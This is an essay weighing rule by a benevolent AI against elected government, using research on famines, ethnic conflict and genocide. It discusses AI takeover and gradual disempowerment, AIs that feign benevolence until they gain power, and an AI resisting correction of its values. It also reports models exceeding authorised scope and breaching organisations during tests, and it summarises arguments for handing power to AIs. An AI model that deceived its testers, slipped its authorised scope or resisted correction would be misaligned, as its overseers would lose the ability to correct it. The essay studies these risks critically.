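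The main Indian case against Sen is Bihar, a poor northern state that suffered a severe drought in 1966–67. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) uses it to dispute Sen's claim that independent India confirms his thesis. He also argues that Sen relies partly on untested assumptions about human motives. Sen writes that a democratic government "cannot help but" try to prevent famine, but a government might calculate that the hungry will not vote, or that voters will blame somebody else.

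How much this damages Sen's claim depends on what happened in Bihar, which is disputed. The authorities declared a famine in 1967, but recorded starvation deaths were in the thousands, not the millions, and large shipments of American grain helped feed people. Sen's defenders and critics can therefore disagree about whether democracy prevented a famine there or allowed one.

Besley and Burgess's results suggest a more modest version of the thesis that fits both readings. Bihar had some of the lowest newspaper circulation of the states in their data. A free press that few people read puts little pressure on a state government, so one would expect a slow and incomplete response there. On this view, famines can still happen in a democracy, but governments respond better as more people can follow what they do and punish them for it.

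### Ethnic groups without a share of power

The best evidence on whether exclusion causes civil wars is in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?* by Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010). With the help of nearly a hundred experts, they recorded how much executive power the leaders of each politically relevant ethnic group in 155 countries held each year from 1946 to 2005. They then counted how often an armed conflict with the government began in a group's name, including only conflicts that killed at least 25 people in battle in a year.

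| Position of the group's leaders | Years observed | Conflicts begun | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior partner in government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner in government | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional power only | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
| No power | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Active discrimination by the state | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Breakaway territory | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Conflicts began in 0.66% of the years in which a group was excluded from central government and in 0.23% of the years in which it was included. This comparison slightly exaggerates the gap because the lower figure covers groups that ran the state more or less alone, which by definition could not rebel against it. Without them, the rate for included groups is 0.33%, and excluded groups were about twice as likely to rebel. But after adjusting for income, population, group size and past conflicts, Cederman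 and colleagues estimate that excluded groups were about three times as likely to rebel, in rich countries as well as poor ones. They also estimate that a country would have to become roughly 27 times richer to offset the extra odds of conflict that come with exclusion.

Even so, most excluded groups did not rebel. At a constant 0.66% a year, a group has a 28% chance of rebelling at least once in fifty years. For exclusion to lead to rebellion, something else has to be present too. For example, in *Political Exclusion, Oil, and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, Asal, Findley and colleagues (2016) found that excluded groups with oil in their home area were more likely to become involved in conflict than excluded groups without it.

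Wimmer, Cederman and Min found in *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (2009) that rebellions are more likely where the state excludes large parts of the population, but that violent infighting is more likely where many rival elites share power. An AI ruler would have an advantage over a fragile power-sharing government because it would have no coalition partners to fight with.

These studies also define exclusion differently from the exclusion argument. Cederman and colleagues count a group as included if its leaders hold real executive power. A dictatorship whose cabinet has ministers from every ethnic group would count as including them all, even though ordinary members could not remove a minister. In a democracy, a minority could vote and sue and still count as excluded because its party never entered government. The results show that ethnic groups tend to fight when rivals control the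 state, but they do not directly show that people fight when they cannot dismiss their rulers.

An AI ruler would leave every ethnic group without executive power but would not put a rival group in charge. Cederman and colleagues found that a group that had recently lost power was 5.3 times as likely to rebel as an included group. Handing authority to an AI would simultaneously take power from every group that held it. Those groups might resent the AI or prefer it to rule by a rival, but no group in the data has faced that choice.

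### Weak states as a rival explanation

James Fearon and David Laitin published the leading alternative explanation in 2003. They argued that ethnic grievances are far too common to explain civil wars, which are rare, and that wars begin where the state is too weak to suppress rebels. In their view, poor countries have more civil wars largely because their governments have worse police and roads and less control of the countryside.

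Cederman and colleagues object to how this research measured grievance. Fearon and Laitin used ethnic fractionalisation, the chance that two randomly chosen citizens belong to different groups. A country split 60–40 scores 0.48 whether the two groups share the cabinet or one bars the other from every public job. The measure describes how diverse a country is, so its failure to predict war is little evidence about whether political inequality predicts war. This is a strong objection to the claim that grievances don't matter, but not to the claim that state weakness matters. Cederman and colleagues themselves found more conflict in poorer countries.

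Weak states support the competence argument less than they first seem to, because a state can be strong without being wise. Several of the twentieth century's aggressors had excellent armies and terrible judgement. An AI ruler might well run a strong state, and a strong enough state could prevent civil war by watching everyone and arresting people before they organised, which would make its subjects even more powerless.

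### Genocide and political mass murder

Genocides are usually deliberate, so the question is which governments choose to commit them. Harff (2003), in *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?*, studied 126 internal wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997. A genocide or politicide (the mass murder of political opponents) began in 35 of them, or 28%. Harff compared those 35 with the other 91 to find what distinguished them.

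The blog post *journal report* (2006) summarises Harff's finding that, after political upheaval, mass killing was more likely in countries with a history of genocide, an autocratic government, an elite with an exclusionary ideology, rulers from an ethnic minority and little foreign trade. Poverty did not predict it. But Harff compared only countries already in turmoil, so poverty could still contribute to mass killing by causing the turmoil.

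Harff estimated that the risk of mass killing was two and a half times higher where the political elite came mainly from an ethnic minority, but this is one of the less secure findings. *Recoding and Reassessing the Ethnicity of Elites* (2015) found that a simple comparison of the cases did not support it, and proposed a different way of classifying elites. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned?*, retested the whole model with more than ten years of new data and found that it gave no usable forecasts without adjustment. He also questioned the importance of ethnic elites and of earlier genocides as warning signs. With only 35 cases of mass killing, reclassifying a few can change the results substantially.

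Autocracy as a cause of mass killing fits the exclusion argument, because people who can't remove a government have fewer ways to stop it from killing them. An exclusionary ideology concerns what rulers want. The effects of autocracy and ideology are hard to separate, since leaders who plan to destroy part of the population have good reason to get rid of elections and courts first. A benevolent AI ruler would have no such plan, so past mass killings are weak evidence about how it would govern.

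### Civilians killed by democracies

Elected governments have also killed civilians on a very large scale. The political scientist Alexander Downes studied wars between states since the early nineteenth century and found that democracies were no less willing than other states to target enemy civilians. They may have been more willing in long wars of attrition. He attributes this targeting mainly to states' desperation to win and to save their own soldiers' lives, and voters can add to that pressure.

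Between 1900 and 1902, the British army held Boer families and Black Africans in camps in South Africa. Tens of thousands died there, mostly children and mostly from disease, largely because of bad planning and neglect. In March 1945, American bombers deliberately burned much of Tokyo in one night, killing about 100,000 people. The commanders knew roughly what incendiary bombs would do to a city built of wood.

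None of the victims could vote in British or American elections, but publicity helped in South Africa. After the campaigner Emily Hobhouse reported on the camps, British politicians took up the issue, the government changed how it ran them, and death rates fell. The prisoners benefited from other people's votes, but most of the deaths had already happened.

An AI ruler that aimed only at the good of the people it governed might have bombed Tokyo for the same reason the Americans did. A very competent one might have found a less destructive way to end the war, or avoided the war altogether. These cases give no evidence that making the American government impossible to remove would have saved anyone in Tokyo.

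### Singapore and the shortage of competent autocracies

Supporters of the competence argument often cite Singapore as a counterexample. The People's Action Party has governed since 1959, with tight limits on the press and a weak opposition for most of that time. The country became rich, and it has had no famine, civil war or massacre since independence in 1965. Lee Kuan Yew, its first prime minister, argued that disciplined government brings faster development. Sen calls this the Lee hypothesis and thinks it relies on a few selected countries. Botswana has also had one of the world's best growth records, and it has been democratic throughout.

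Singapore counts against the claim that limited political competition soon leads to disaster, but it is a much less convincing model for an AI ruler. It holds regular elections, and its leaders changed several policies after the ruling party's vote fell to about 60% in 2011. It is also a wealthy trading city that imports most of its food and has no poor rural provinces, so a famine would be unlikely there under almost any government.

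One country's record also cannot show that a risk is small. If governments like Singapore's had a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, or about one per century, Singapore would still have had a 54% chance of getting through its first 61 years without one. To be 95% confident that the annual risk was below 1%, a researcher would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, or five countries with records like Singapore's. Showing with the same confidence that the risk was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years.

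More examples of competent autocracies are harder to find than it might seem, because people tend to identify them by the absence of disaster. In 1957, China could have been considered one. Its grain output had grown almost every year since 1949, its public health campaigns had reduced disease in the countryside, and in many ways its economy was doing better than India's. Two years later the famine began. Indonesia also looked well run during decades of growth, until the financial crisis of 1997. Sen argues that poor Indonesians did not miss democracy while the economy grew, but had no effective voice when it collapsed. Anyone who now excludes China and Indonesia from the competent autocracies is using the later disasters to judge their competence.

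### Wealth, reverse causation and central planning

Rich countries rarely have famines under any form of government, and most long-established democracies are rich. Only poor democracies can really test Sen's thesis, and few of them have faced a severe drought. This makes Besley and Burgess's comparison of Indian states valuable, since the states shared a constitution and income did not explain which governments responded.

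Causation can also run the other way, because disasters can destroy democracy. Somalia's famine of the early 1990s, which Sen counts among the famines of dictatorial regimes, came after the dictator had fallen and civil war had wrecked the state. The war left the country without elections and short of food. In their study of ethnic groups, Cederman and colleagues guarded against a similar mistake by recording each group's position before fighting began. This does not account for governments that exclude a group because they already expect it to rebel. If those governments are often right, exclusion will look more dangerous than it is.

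Some of the famine deaths that people attribute to dictatorship may be due to central planning. Meng and colleagues note that over 60% of famine deaths in the twentieth century occurred in non-market economies, chiefly China, the Soviet Union and North Korea. These countries had no free elections, but their governments also controlled food production and punished people for trading or storing grain, so when the plan failed, people had no other source of food. An AI ruler could leave farming and trade to private markets, and a good economic adviser would probably tell it to. But governments would have found it hard to impose central planning on peasants who could vote.

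### What the record can say about a non-human ruler

The record supports the exclusion argument better than the claim that political disasters are mostly failures of intelligence. Bengal's officials had a manual for preventing famine, and China's defence minister had warned its leaders. Indian states share a constitution, but those with more newspaper readers did more to help the hungry. Most genocides were not mistakes. But the record does not show that powerlessness is enough to cause a disaster. Most excluded ethnic groups never rebelled, and China has gone more than sixty years without another famine.

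It is much harder to say how many lives better judgement would have saved. For China's famine, a rough guide is the estimate that rigid quotas caused 32% to 43% of the deaths, most of which an AI ruler could probably have prevented. Nobody has a comparable figure for the other cases. Incompetence and exclusion are also hard to separate in human governments, because rulers who silence their critics soon stop hearing about their own mistakes. An AI with its own sources of information could learn of some mistakes without critics, but it could not make itself believe a warning it had already judged to be wrong.

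The worst human rulers were ignorant and callous as well as impossible to remove, so the death toll from past dictatorships is not a valid estimate of the risk from a benevolent AI. There have been hardly any competent, benevolent rulers whom nobody could overrule, so the lack of any known disaster under one would not show that such an AI would be safe.

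## What a ruler's benevolence does and does not secure

Defenders of AI rule can respond to this record by arguing that most rulers who let their subjects die either wanted them dead or cared little whether they lived. On this view, a benevolent AI would care about everyone it governed, so its subjects would remain protected even after losing their power.

Benevolence is a good safeguard against genocide and famines like Bengal's, because a ruler that cares about people does not need elections to make it protect them. It is a weaker one against famines like China's, because China's leaders did not aim to starve the peasants. It also gives nobody the power to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

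### Four properties of benevolence

For a ruler that nobody can remove, benevolence has to cover four properties, and an AI could have some of them without the others.

| Property | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Meaning well to everyone | The ruler sacrifices people it does not care about |
| Being right about what is good | The ruler sincerely sacrifices people for a mistaken ideal |
| Staying benevolent | A good ruler turns into a bad one after an update, an attack or a change of mind |
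| Being shown to be benevolent | People hand power to an AI that only seems good, or refuse one that is |

Calling an AI ruler benevolent assumes only that it means well. It could still be mistaken about what is good, and competence would not correct the mistake, because a ruler can pursue a mistaken aim skilfully. A country deciding whether to hand over power could not assume even that the AI meant well. Since the decision would be irreversible, the country would need good evidence beforehand that the AI meant well, had the right idea of what is good and would not change for the worse.

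### Wrongs that a society does not see

Sincere people have often done terrible things. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argues that our own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe now without knowing it. He means wrongdoing that is serious, large in scale and widely shared, comparable to victimising about a million people a year. Almost every past society committed such wrongs, and many of its members thought well of themselves. The Romans, for example, were proud of having abolished human sacrifice while they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams admits that he is not a historian and that his view of the wrongdoers' sincerity is largely an impression.

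His other argument needs no history. Suppose a society is 95% confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that its practice is not catastrophically wrong. The questions might include abortion, prisons, world poverty and the treatment of animals. Its confidence that it is right about all of them should then be only

0.95¹⁵ ≈ 46%.

An AI that was 99% reliable on each question would do much better, with an 86% chance of avoiding every mistake. But a single ruler's answers may not be independent. If all 15 followed from one moral theory that had a 5% chance of being false, the AI would have a 95% chance of getting them all right and a 5% chance of getting them all wrong. The average number of mistakes would still be 0.75, as in Williams's example, but they would all happen together, and nobody could overrule the ruler.

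Williams assumes that there are moral facts, which many people deny. His list also includes wrongs that would not count as catastrophic political decisions, such as divorce, which he includes because it breaks a solemn promise. The argument still applies to slavery and genocide. Even if there are no moral facts, a ruler can make a grave mistake by its subjects' considered values.

An invented case shows how this could happen under a ruler that means well. In a hard winter, the northern provinces run short of electricity. The grid can either heat homes or power data centres that run ten million digital minds, which are computer programs that may or may not have feelings. Cutting the heating will kill 20,000 people, while cutting power to the data centres will permanently destroy the programs. After long study, the AI ruler sincerely believes that each digital mind matters one hundredth as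 much as a person. It therefore treats the loss of all ten million as equivalent to 100,000 human deaths, and turns off the heating.

If the programs feel nothing, 20,000 people have died for no reason, under a ruler that wished them well and correctly forecast every death. The decision depended on whether a digital mind matters more or less than 1/500 of a person (20,000 divided by ten million), and no forecasting record can settle that. Telling the AI to serve everyone it governs would not have helped either, because the dispute is over who counts as "everyone". A less confident AI could make the same choice. If it saw a 99% chance that the programs felt nothing and a 1% chance that they mattered as much as people, its expected total would again be 100,000.

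An elected government would almost certainly heat the homes, because northerners can vote and the programs can't. That would be right if the programs feel nothing, but terribly wrong if they suffer. Voters' tendency to put themselves first makes some moral mistakes less likely and others more likely, but it mostly protects against famines and other disasters that strike the voters themselves.

Williams doubts that a society can protect itself by playing safe, because many mistakes have an opposite that is also a mistake. A country may fight too many foreign wars, but it may also fail to rescue people from tyrants. He recommends getting better at recognising wrongs and staying flexible enough to correct them. As a warning, he cites the Corwin Amendment, which the US Congress passed in 1861 to stop states from seceding. If the states had ratified it, the federal government could never have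 abolished slavery. An AI ruler might well recognise a wrong sooner than voters would, and it could change a law overnight. But if the AI itself is mistaken, its subjects can see the wrong and have no lawful way to end it, which is the position that the Corwin Amendment would have created.

### Why states look after people they need

Even a good ruler may not stay good, but human rulers have had reasons to look after their subjects that do not depend on kindness. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that governments serve people partly because voters can punish them, but perhaps even more because they need people as taxpayers, workers, soldiers and officials willing to carry out orders. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and even a totalitarian state needs human police, who can refuse orders to shoot.

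States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. They can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army without taxing the rest of the population. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every state in a similar position. Taxes would come mainly from AI companies' profits, machines would do much of the work of the police and army, and AI systems would draft and interpret laws that few people could follow. Elections could continue but matter less and less. This could happen even if every AI system did what its users asked, because companies and countries that kept people in charge could lose out to those that did not.

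*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests how this might begin. People will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI systems. Those teams' work could win if it costs less, even if it reflects human values less well.

An AI ruler would start where the scenario of Kulveit and colleagues ends, without needing people to run the state, because copies of the AI could be its tax collectors, engineers and police. A human king who turned cruel would still need soldiers, and some of them might desert. If an AI ruler changed in the same way, it would not depend on people who could refuse to help, so nothing would stop it from imposing its new aims on its subjects.

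A ruler's dependence on people protects them less than it may seem. China's government needed its peasants' grain in 1959 and took so much of it that millions starved. Slave owners depended on slaves for almost everything. A ruler who needs people has a reason to keep them working, but not necessarily to treat them well. Kulveit and colleagues make the more modest point that systems that fail to meet basic human needs have eventually collapsed. A government run by machines might fail to meet those needs without collapsing.

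It is unclear what could replace this dependence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest legal limits on what AI may decide, taxes on AI revenue, and AI delegates that speak for individual people. But they expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Some remedies could backfire. For example, people who live on state payments would depend on a state that no longer depends on them. An AI ruler by definition rules out the remedies that give people real power over the government. Its subjects would have to rely on its training, or on a requirement that several AIs agree before any of them acts. But AIs with similar training might share a flaw.

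The same reasoning counts against representative systems. An elected government funded by AI profits and in command of automated police would also have less to lose by ignoring an election. Representative government keeps its advantage only if voters can still enforce election results.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios in which people lose power to AI leave out resistance. In his view, they include only feedback that makes things worse, as if people would not organise, strike or vote to stop the loss. He expects the spread of AI to stall or reverse in some places. This is a good reason to doubt that disempowerment is nearly inevitable, but it is less reassuring once an AI controls the police. Jedlička also thinks the spread of AI could bring major social conflict. If he is right, trying to install an AI ruler could start the kind of war that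 its supporters hope it would prevent.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only when people have lost both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it. An AI ruler's subjects would lose their influence as soon as the AI took power. They might regain it if the AI chose to step down, so the AI would decide whether the loss was permanent.

### How people could know that an AI is benevolent

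Behavioural tests are weaker evidence of an AI's benevolence than of its skill. An AI that cannot forecast a famine will fail a forecasting test, but an AI that is only pretending to be benevolent has a strong reason to behave well until it has power.

Suppose people are 90% confident that an AI is benevolent. A benevolent AI would pass their tests 99% of the time, and a pretender clever enough to recognise a test would pass 95% of the time. If the AI passes, their confidence should rise to

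(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 90.4%.

They have learned almost nothing. If they could also inspect the AI's internal workings in a way that caught nine out of ten pretenders, a pass would raise their confidence that it is benevolent to about 98.9%. This would be a large improvement, but would still leave about a 1 in 90 chance of handing permanent power to a pretender.

Current AI systems do not reliably stay within their authorised scope, which is a much easier standard to meet than ruling benevolently. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in the company's own tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Two months earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models broke into three real organisations during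 misconfigured security tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*).

Neither case shows that the models meant harm, since a system can exceed its authority while pursuing the task it was given. OpenAI's tests also worked, because the company found the problem while it could still cancel the release. A country that found a similar fault in an AI already governing it would not have that option.

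### The case for handing over power

All these doubts must be weighed against the faults of human decision-makers. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) makes perhaps the boldest recent case for AI rule in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*. He argues that we should leave most high-stakes decisions to AIs that study moral questions carefully and change their minds for good reasons. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, identifies him as Matthew Adelstein, a former visiting scholar there.

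He does not want this to happen soon. The AIs would first need to show that they are not scheming, that they are good at philosophy and that they do not want to make their present values permanent. They would also need far greater intelligence than ours, a record of good decisions in less important jobs such as running a company, and stable preferences, which he thinks today's systems lack.

Bentham's Bulldog argues that if AIs met those conditions, they would be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and fast enough to cope with very rapid technological change. He draws on Williams's history of moral blindness and doubts that good advice would cure it. People who conclude that they should stop eating meat or give most of their money away rarely do so. Voters advised by a wise AI would probably accept the advice they found comfortable and ignore the rest. This is a weakness of AI-assisted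 governance, and it is worst where voters gain from the wrong they are doing.

He also rejects a human veto, on the grounds that letting a beginner block Magnus Carlsen's moves would not improve the chess champion's play. But Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning, while the AI and the northerners in the electricity case might not agree on what counts as a good outcome.

Bentham's Bulldog responds to the charge that AI rule would disenfranchise people by arguing that an AI with better moral judgement would notice if that was a serious wrong and act accordingly. But if it concluded that people should be able to remove it, it would stop being an AI ruler. He adds that digital minds could eventually vastly outnumber humans, so AI rule might benefit billions of them for every human who lost a vote. The same form of argument, that benefits to a larger group outweigh harm to a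 smaller one, led to the northerners' deaths in the electricity case.

He suggests a compromise in which humans keep control of the solar system and AIs decide what happens in the rest of the universe. Human governments would still be responsible for preventing famines and wars on Earth, so the proposal hardly supports putting an AI in charge of people.

Bentham's Bulldog is mainly concerned with how far the world might fall short of the best possible one, rather than with catastrophe in the ordinary sense. He guesses that a world guided by a fair compromise between moral theories would have less than 10% of the best world's value, and that a world guided by no moral theory would have less than 10% of that, or under 1% of the best. On those figures alone, a gamble with a 2% chance of the best world and a 98% chance of a worthless one would have a higher expected value than the unguided world.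 He does not recommend that gamble, and his conditions would forbid it. But someone whose first aim is to avoid famine, war and collapse has no reason to accept figures that make such a gamble look attractive.

Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?* gives a "maybe 60%" chance that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions. It says AIs that fell short would still probably come closer than humans.

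An AI ruler with fixed values could never correct a moral mistake, but one that revised its values could reason its way into a new mistake and lose its benevolence. Bentham's Bulldog wants values that change only for good reasons, but the AI ruler alone would decide which reasons were good.

One commenter on the essay at Forethought argued that nobody can check an AI's moral answers while philosophers disagree about the right ones. Another feared that a company or state could build a virtuous AI, wait until people had given it power and then rewrite it. Bentham's Bulldog replied that an AI under such control would not be virtuous, and that he favours handing over power only if people have guarantees. The first reply does not address this fear, because the AI could be virtuous at the handover and be rewritten a year later. The second makes his claim much easier to defend, but it leaves open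 whether anyone could ever give those guarantees.

### Whether a human seizure of power would be worse

A different argument for AI rule compares it with a worse alternative than parliament, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of the world. Tom Davidson (2025) makes this comparison in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty in humans, whereas developers can watch an AI throughout its training and try to reward only good behaviour. He therefore expects the average AI to have better values than the average person.

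But the AI that seized power would not be an average one. Davidson worries that people know much less about future AIs' values than about human ones, and a wider range of possible values makes the worst cases worse. Suppose a score for good values follows a bell curve, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for people, and an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 3 for AIs. If only those who score below −2 seize power, the people who do so average about −2.4 and the AIs about −3.6, even though AIs as a whole have the higher average.

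Davidson thinks this picture overstates the danger from AI. Whether someone seizes power depends more on their respect for law and other people's rights than on their long-term goals, so an AI could break every rule and still want good things for people. Human usurpers are also more likely than AIs to be vengeful or sadistic. He leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one, but he calls his work a rough note and warns that future training may reward finishing tasks more than kindness. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* says some people who considered the question earlier leaned the other way.

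Davidson compares takeover by an AI with takeover by a human dictator. People would give an AI ruler its power, so it need not be the kind of AI that would seize power, and the alternative would be an elected government. The comparison therefore matters mainly if elected governments are unlikely to last.

A superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any person or organisation, could probably defeat any army or police force sent against it. If the head of the project that built it ignored an order from the president or the legislature, they might be unable to enforce it. Elections would then continue only as long as whoever controlled the AI allowed them to. This would be true whether a democracy or a dictatorship had built the AI, and even if the AI did exactly what its controllers wanted.

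This possibility weakens the case for handing over power, because a careful handover needs someone in charge who is willing to wait for the evidence, and a project leader with sole control of a superintelligence could skip all of Bentham's Bulldog's conditions. It also weakens the case for representative government, which cannot prevent catastrophes once it no longer exists.

Advanced AI would not necessarily end elected government. The scientists who built the atomic bomb did not use it to take over their government, and several rival AIs might keep one another in check. Elected governments would be more likely to survive if AI advanced slowly, many people controlled it, and no new generation of AI could overpower all the copies of the previous one. But wide control would be hard to achieve because the most advanced systems need supercomputers, and it would also give more people dangerous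 abilities.

An AI could instead protect elections and refuse any order to end them, including orders from its own developers. It would use its power to keep people in charge, which may be the best available use of benevolence. However, engineers would have to specify what it should protect almost perfectly the first time, because an AI that resisted attacks on democracy might also resist attempts to correct its idea of democracy. For example, if it treated the present voting age as part of democracy, no majority could ever change the voting age.

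## How mistakes are noticed and reversed under each system

A ruler that means well can still make a grave mistake, so much depends on *c*, the chance that somebody corrects it in time. If *e* is the chance of making such a mistake, the risk of catastrophe from a single decision is *e* × (1 − *c*). Governments face many grave decisions, and a small risk on each one adds up.

Suppose an elected government gets 5% of its most serious decisions wrong and corrects 90% of those mistakes in time. Suppose an AI ruler gets only 1% wrong but never corrects itself, and nobody can overrule it. These figures are invented, and the last column of the table assumes that the decisions are independent.

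| | Mistakes | Corrected in time | Catastrophe per decision | At least one in 100 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elected government | 5% | 90% | 0.5% | 39% |
| AI ruler that never corrects itself | 1% | 0% | 1% | 63% |
| AI ruler that corrects half its mistakes | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 39% |

With these figures, the AI ruler makes a fifth as many mistakes as the representative system, but it is still more dangerous if it never corrects them. A benevolent AI would want to correct its mistakes, and it would be the safer ruler if it corrected more than half of them. Popper asked how to limit the damage that bad rulers do, but for a benevolent ruler the question is whether it could notice enough of its own mistakes to reach that threshold.

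### How representative systems correct mistakes

To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to a policy, and somebody with the power to change the policy has to believe them. China's leaders heard in 1959 that famine was coming, but many of them did not believe it.

A representative system divides this work among several institutions. In the grain case, a newspaper could report hunger in the north within days but could not close the ports. A court could suspend exports quickly, but only if someone sued and could argue that they were unlawful. A protest would show the cabinet how many people were angry enough to lose a day's pay. An election could remove the whole cabinet, but it might be three years away, and each voter would have to judge the ports, taxes and schools with a single vote. Elections probably have most of their effect before they are held, by giving ministers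 a reason to read the newspapers and take the protest seriously.

None of these checks has to be reliable on its own. If the press, the courts, protest and the parliamentary opposition each had only a 45% chance of getting a mistake reversed, and they failed independently, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

1 − 0.55⁴ ≈ 91%.

In practice, the checks in a representative system often fail together. In the first months of a popular war, editors, judges and opposition leaders may all stay silent for the same reason, and having several checks then gives little more protection than having one.

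Protest sometimes helps reverse a policy even when people cannot vote the government out. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) describes the end of China's "zero covid" policy, under which officials had enforced strict lockdowns for nearly three years. In November 2022 protesters in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, and on 7 December the government announced its most sweeping easing of restrictions since the pandemic began. It also detained or pressured some of the protesters, who had taken a serious personal risk to tell it what they thought. The lockdowns were straining the economy too, so the protests may only have hastened the change.

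### Slow disasters and fast ones

Correction only helps if it arrives before the harm becomes permanent. If a correction is equally likely to come at any moment, the chance that it comes in time is

*c* = 1 − exp(−*T* / *D*),

where *T* is the time available and *D* is the average delay. Suppose an elected government takes four months on average to reverse a grave mistake. The AI ruler never recognises half of its mistakes but reverses the others within a day on average. With the same error rates as before, 5% and 1%, the chance of a catastrophe per decision depends heavily on the kind of disaster.

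| Disaster | Time before the harm is permanent | Elected government | AI ruler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine | 12 months | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Epidemic | 1 month | 3.9% | 0.5% |
| Missile launch | 30 minutes | 5% | 1% |

With these invented figures, the elected government does better only against disasters that take more than about nine months to become permanent. The exact threshold means little, because elected governments often act much faster than this in an emergency. But with any figures, getting the first decision right matters more when there is less time to correct a mistake.

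An intercontinental nuclear missile arrives about half an hour after launch, and nobody can call it back. The American president alone can order a nuclear strike, so the United States already relies on one person's judgement for this decision. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed requiring a declaration of war before a nuclear first strike, but Congress has not passed such a law.

The competence argument is therefore strongest here, provided that the AI does judge better than humans. Payne's simulated crises do not establish that it does, because no humans took part.

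Mistakes can be corrected within minutes, but only from inside the system. In November 1979, a training scenario made American warning computers display a large Soviet attack, and officers found that the satellites and radars showed no missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to be much larger. Neither correction needed an election, and the second happened in a dictatorship. In both cases, someone had evidence or reasoning that the computer's fault did not affect.

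Elected governments can also correct some mistakes in advance. A legislature that debates launch rules in a quiet year has months to find a flaw, while a president in a crisis would have minutes. An AI ruler could review its own rules in the same way, and much faster, but it would be relying on the same judgement that produced them.

### Why rulers without critics are misinformed

The economist Ronald Wintrobe gave the standard account of how rulers lose information when people are afraid to criticise them. In *The Dictator's Dilemma* (2012), he points out that dictators, despite their enormous power, cannot use force or money to find out whether their people's devotion is genuine. Repression makes this worse because it gives everyone a reason to pretend. Putkaradze (2023), in *The Dictator Dilemma*, describes a broader problem in which a dictator constantly receives distorted information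 and never learns the true state of the country.

*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) turns Wintrobe's idea into a formal model. When a regime is very repressive, neither the ruler nor the opposition can tell how popular the ruler is. The ruler then has to decide whether to send out the police without knowing whether there is a threat. Some autocrats hold partly free elections to learn about discontent in a way they can control.

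In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceauşescu gave a speech from a balcony in Bucharest condemning unrest in another city, apparently expecting the crowd to support him. The crowd turned on him, and he fled the next day.

The economist Timur Kuran calls hiding one's real views "preference falsification". He used it to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone, including the revolutionaries. Suppose ten people in a town all dislike the government. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on up to nine. Once the first person protests, all ten end up protesting. But if the person who needed one companion had needed two, the first would protest alone and the other nine would stay home. Before that day, the two versions of the town would look the same, even to someone counting past protests.

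Some autocracies are better informed. The economist David Yang contrasts an older kind, which relies on fear and learns little, with the kind China developed. The Chinese government used economic rewards to give people a stake in the regime, and a sophisticated bureaucracy and technology to manage information. Yang adds that slower growth could push China back towards control by fear.

A benevolent AI ruler would not punish critics, so its subjects would have less reason to hide their views. They might still be careful, because people who depend on a single, permanent authority for their jobs, pensions and hospital care have a reason not to annoy it, even if it has never retaliated against anyone. They also could not be sure that it would never change.

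### Whether an AI with vast amounts of data needs dissent

An AI ruler might avoid this problem by relying on what people do instead of what they say. It could measure hunger from food sales and hospital admissions without asking anyone's opinion of the government.

The political scientist Eddie Yang found in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that AI can fail when its data come from frightened people. According to Crooked Timber's *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (2023), he used 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. The more repression there was, the less accurately AI could censor, especially during political crises, because people who censor themselves leave little for a system to learn from. Adding more data did not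 easily solve the problem, though data from freer countries helped.

Censorship is a special case because it depends on detecting opinions that people want to hide, whereas hungry people usually want the government to find them. Even so, rare problems are hard to detect. Anastasopoulos and Lian imagine a system that scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. If it is 99% accurate, it finds nearly all ten but also flags about 10,000 innocent people.

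The same arithmetic applies to a benevolent search. Suppose an AI monitors a million villages, ten of which are starving, with the same accuracy. If people complain in 80% of the starving villages and 0.1% of the others, about 18 of the roughly 10,000 flagged villages will have complained, and 8 of those will be starving. If people in the starving villages are too resigned to complain, the AI has to inspect all 10,000. A very capable AI could perhaps do that, so for facts of this kind dissent mostly saves it time.

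An AI ruler would find dissent harder to replace when people dispute the decision itself. It could learn from food sales that northerners are eating less, but not whether they would accept a hungry winter to keep the clinics supplied, or whether they think the AI had any right to decide that for them. It could ask them, but it would still have to notice that its own reasoning was at fault, and people who disagree with it are the most likely to point that out.

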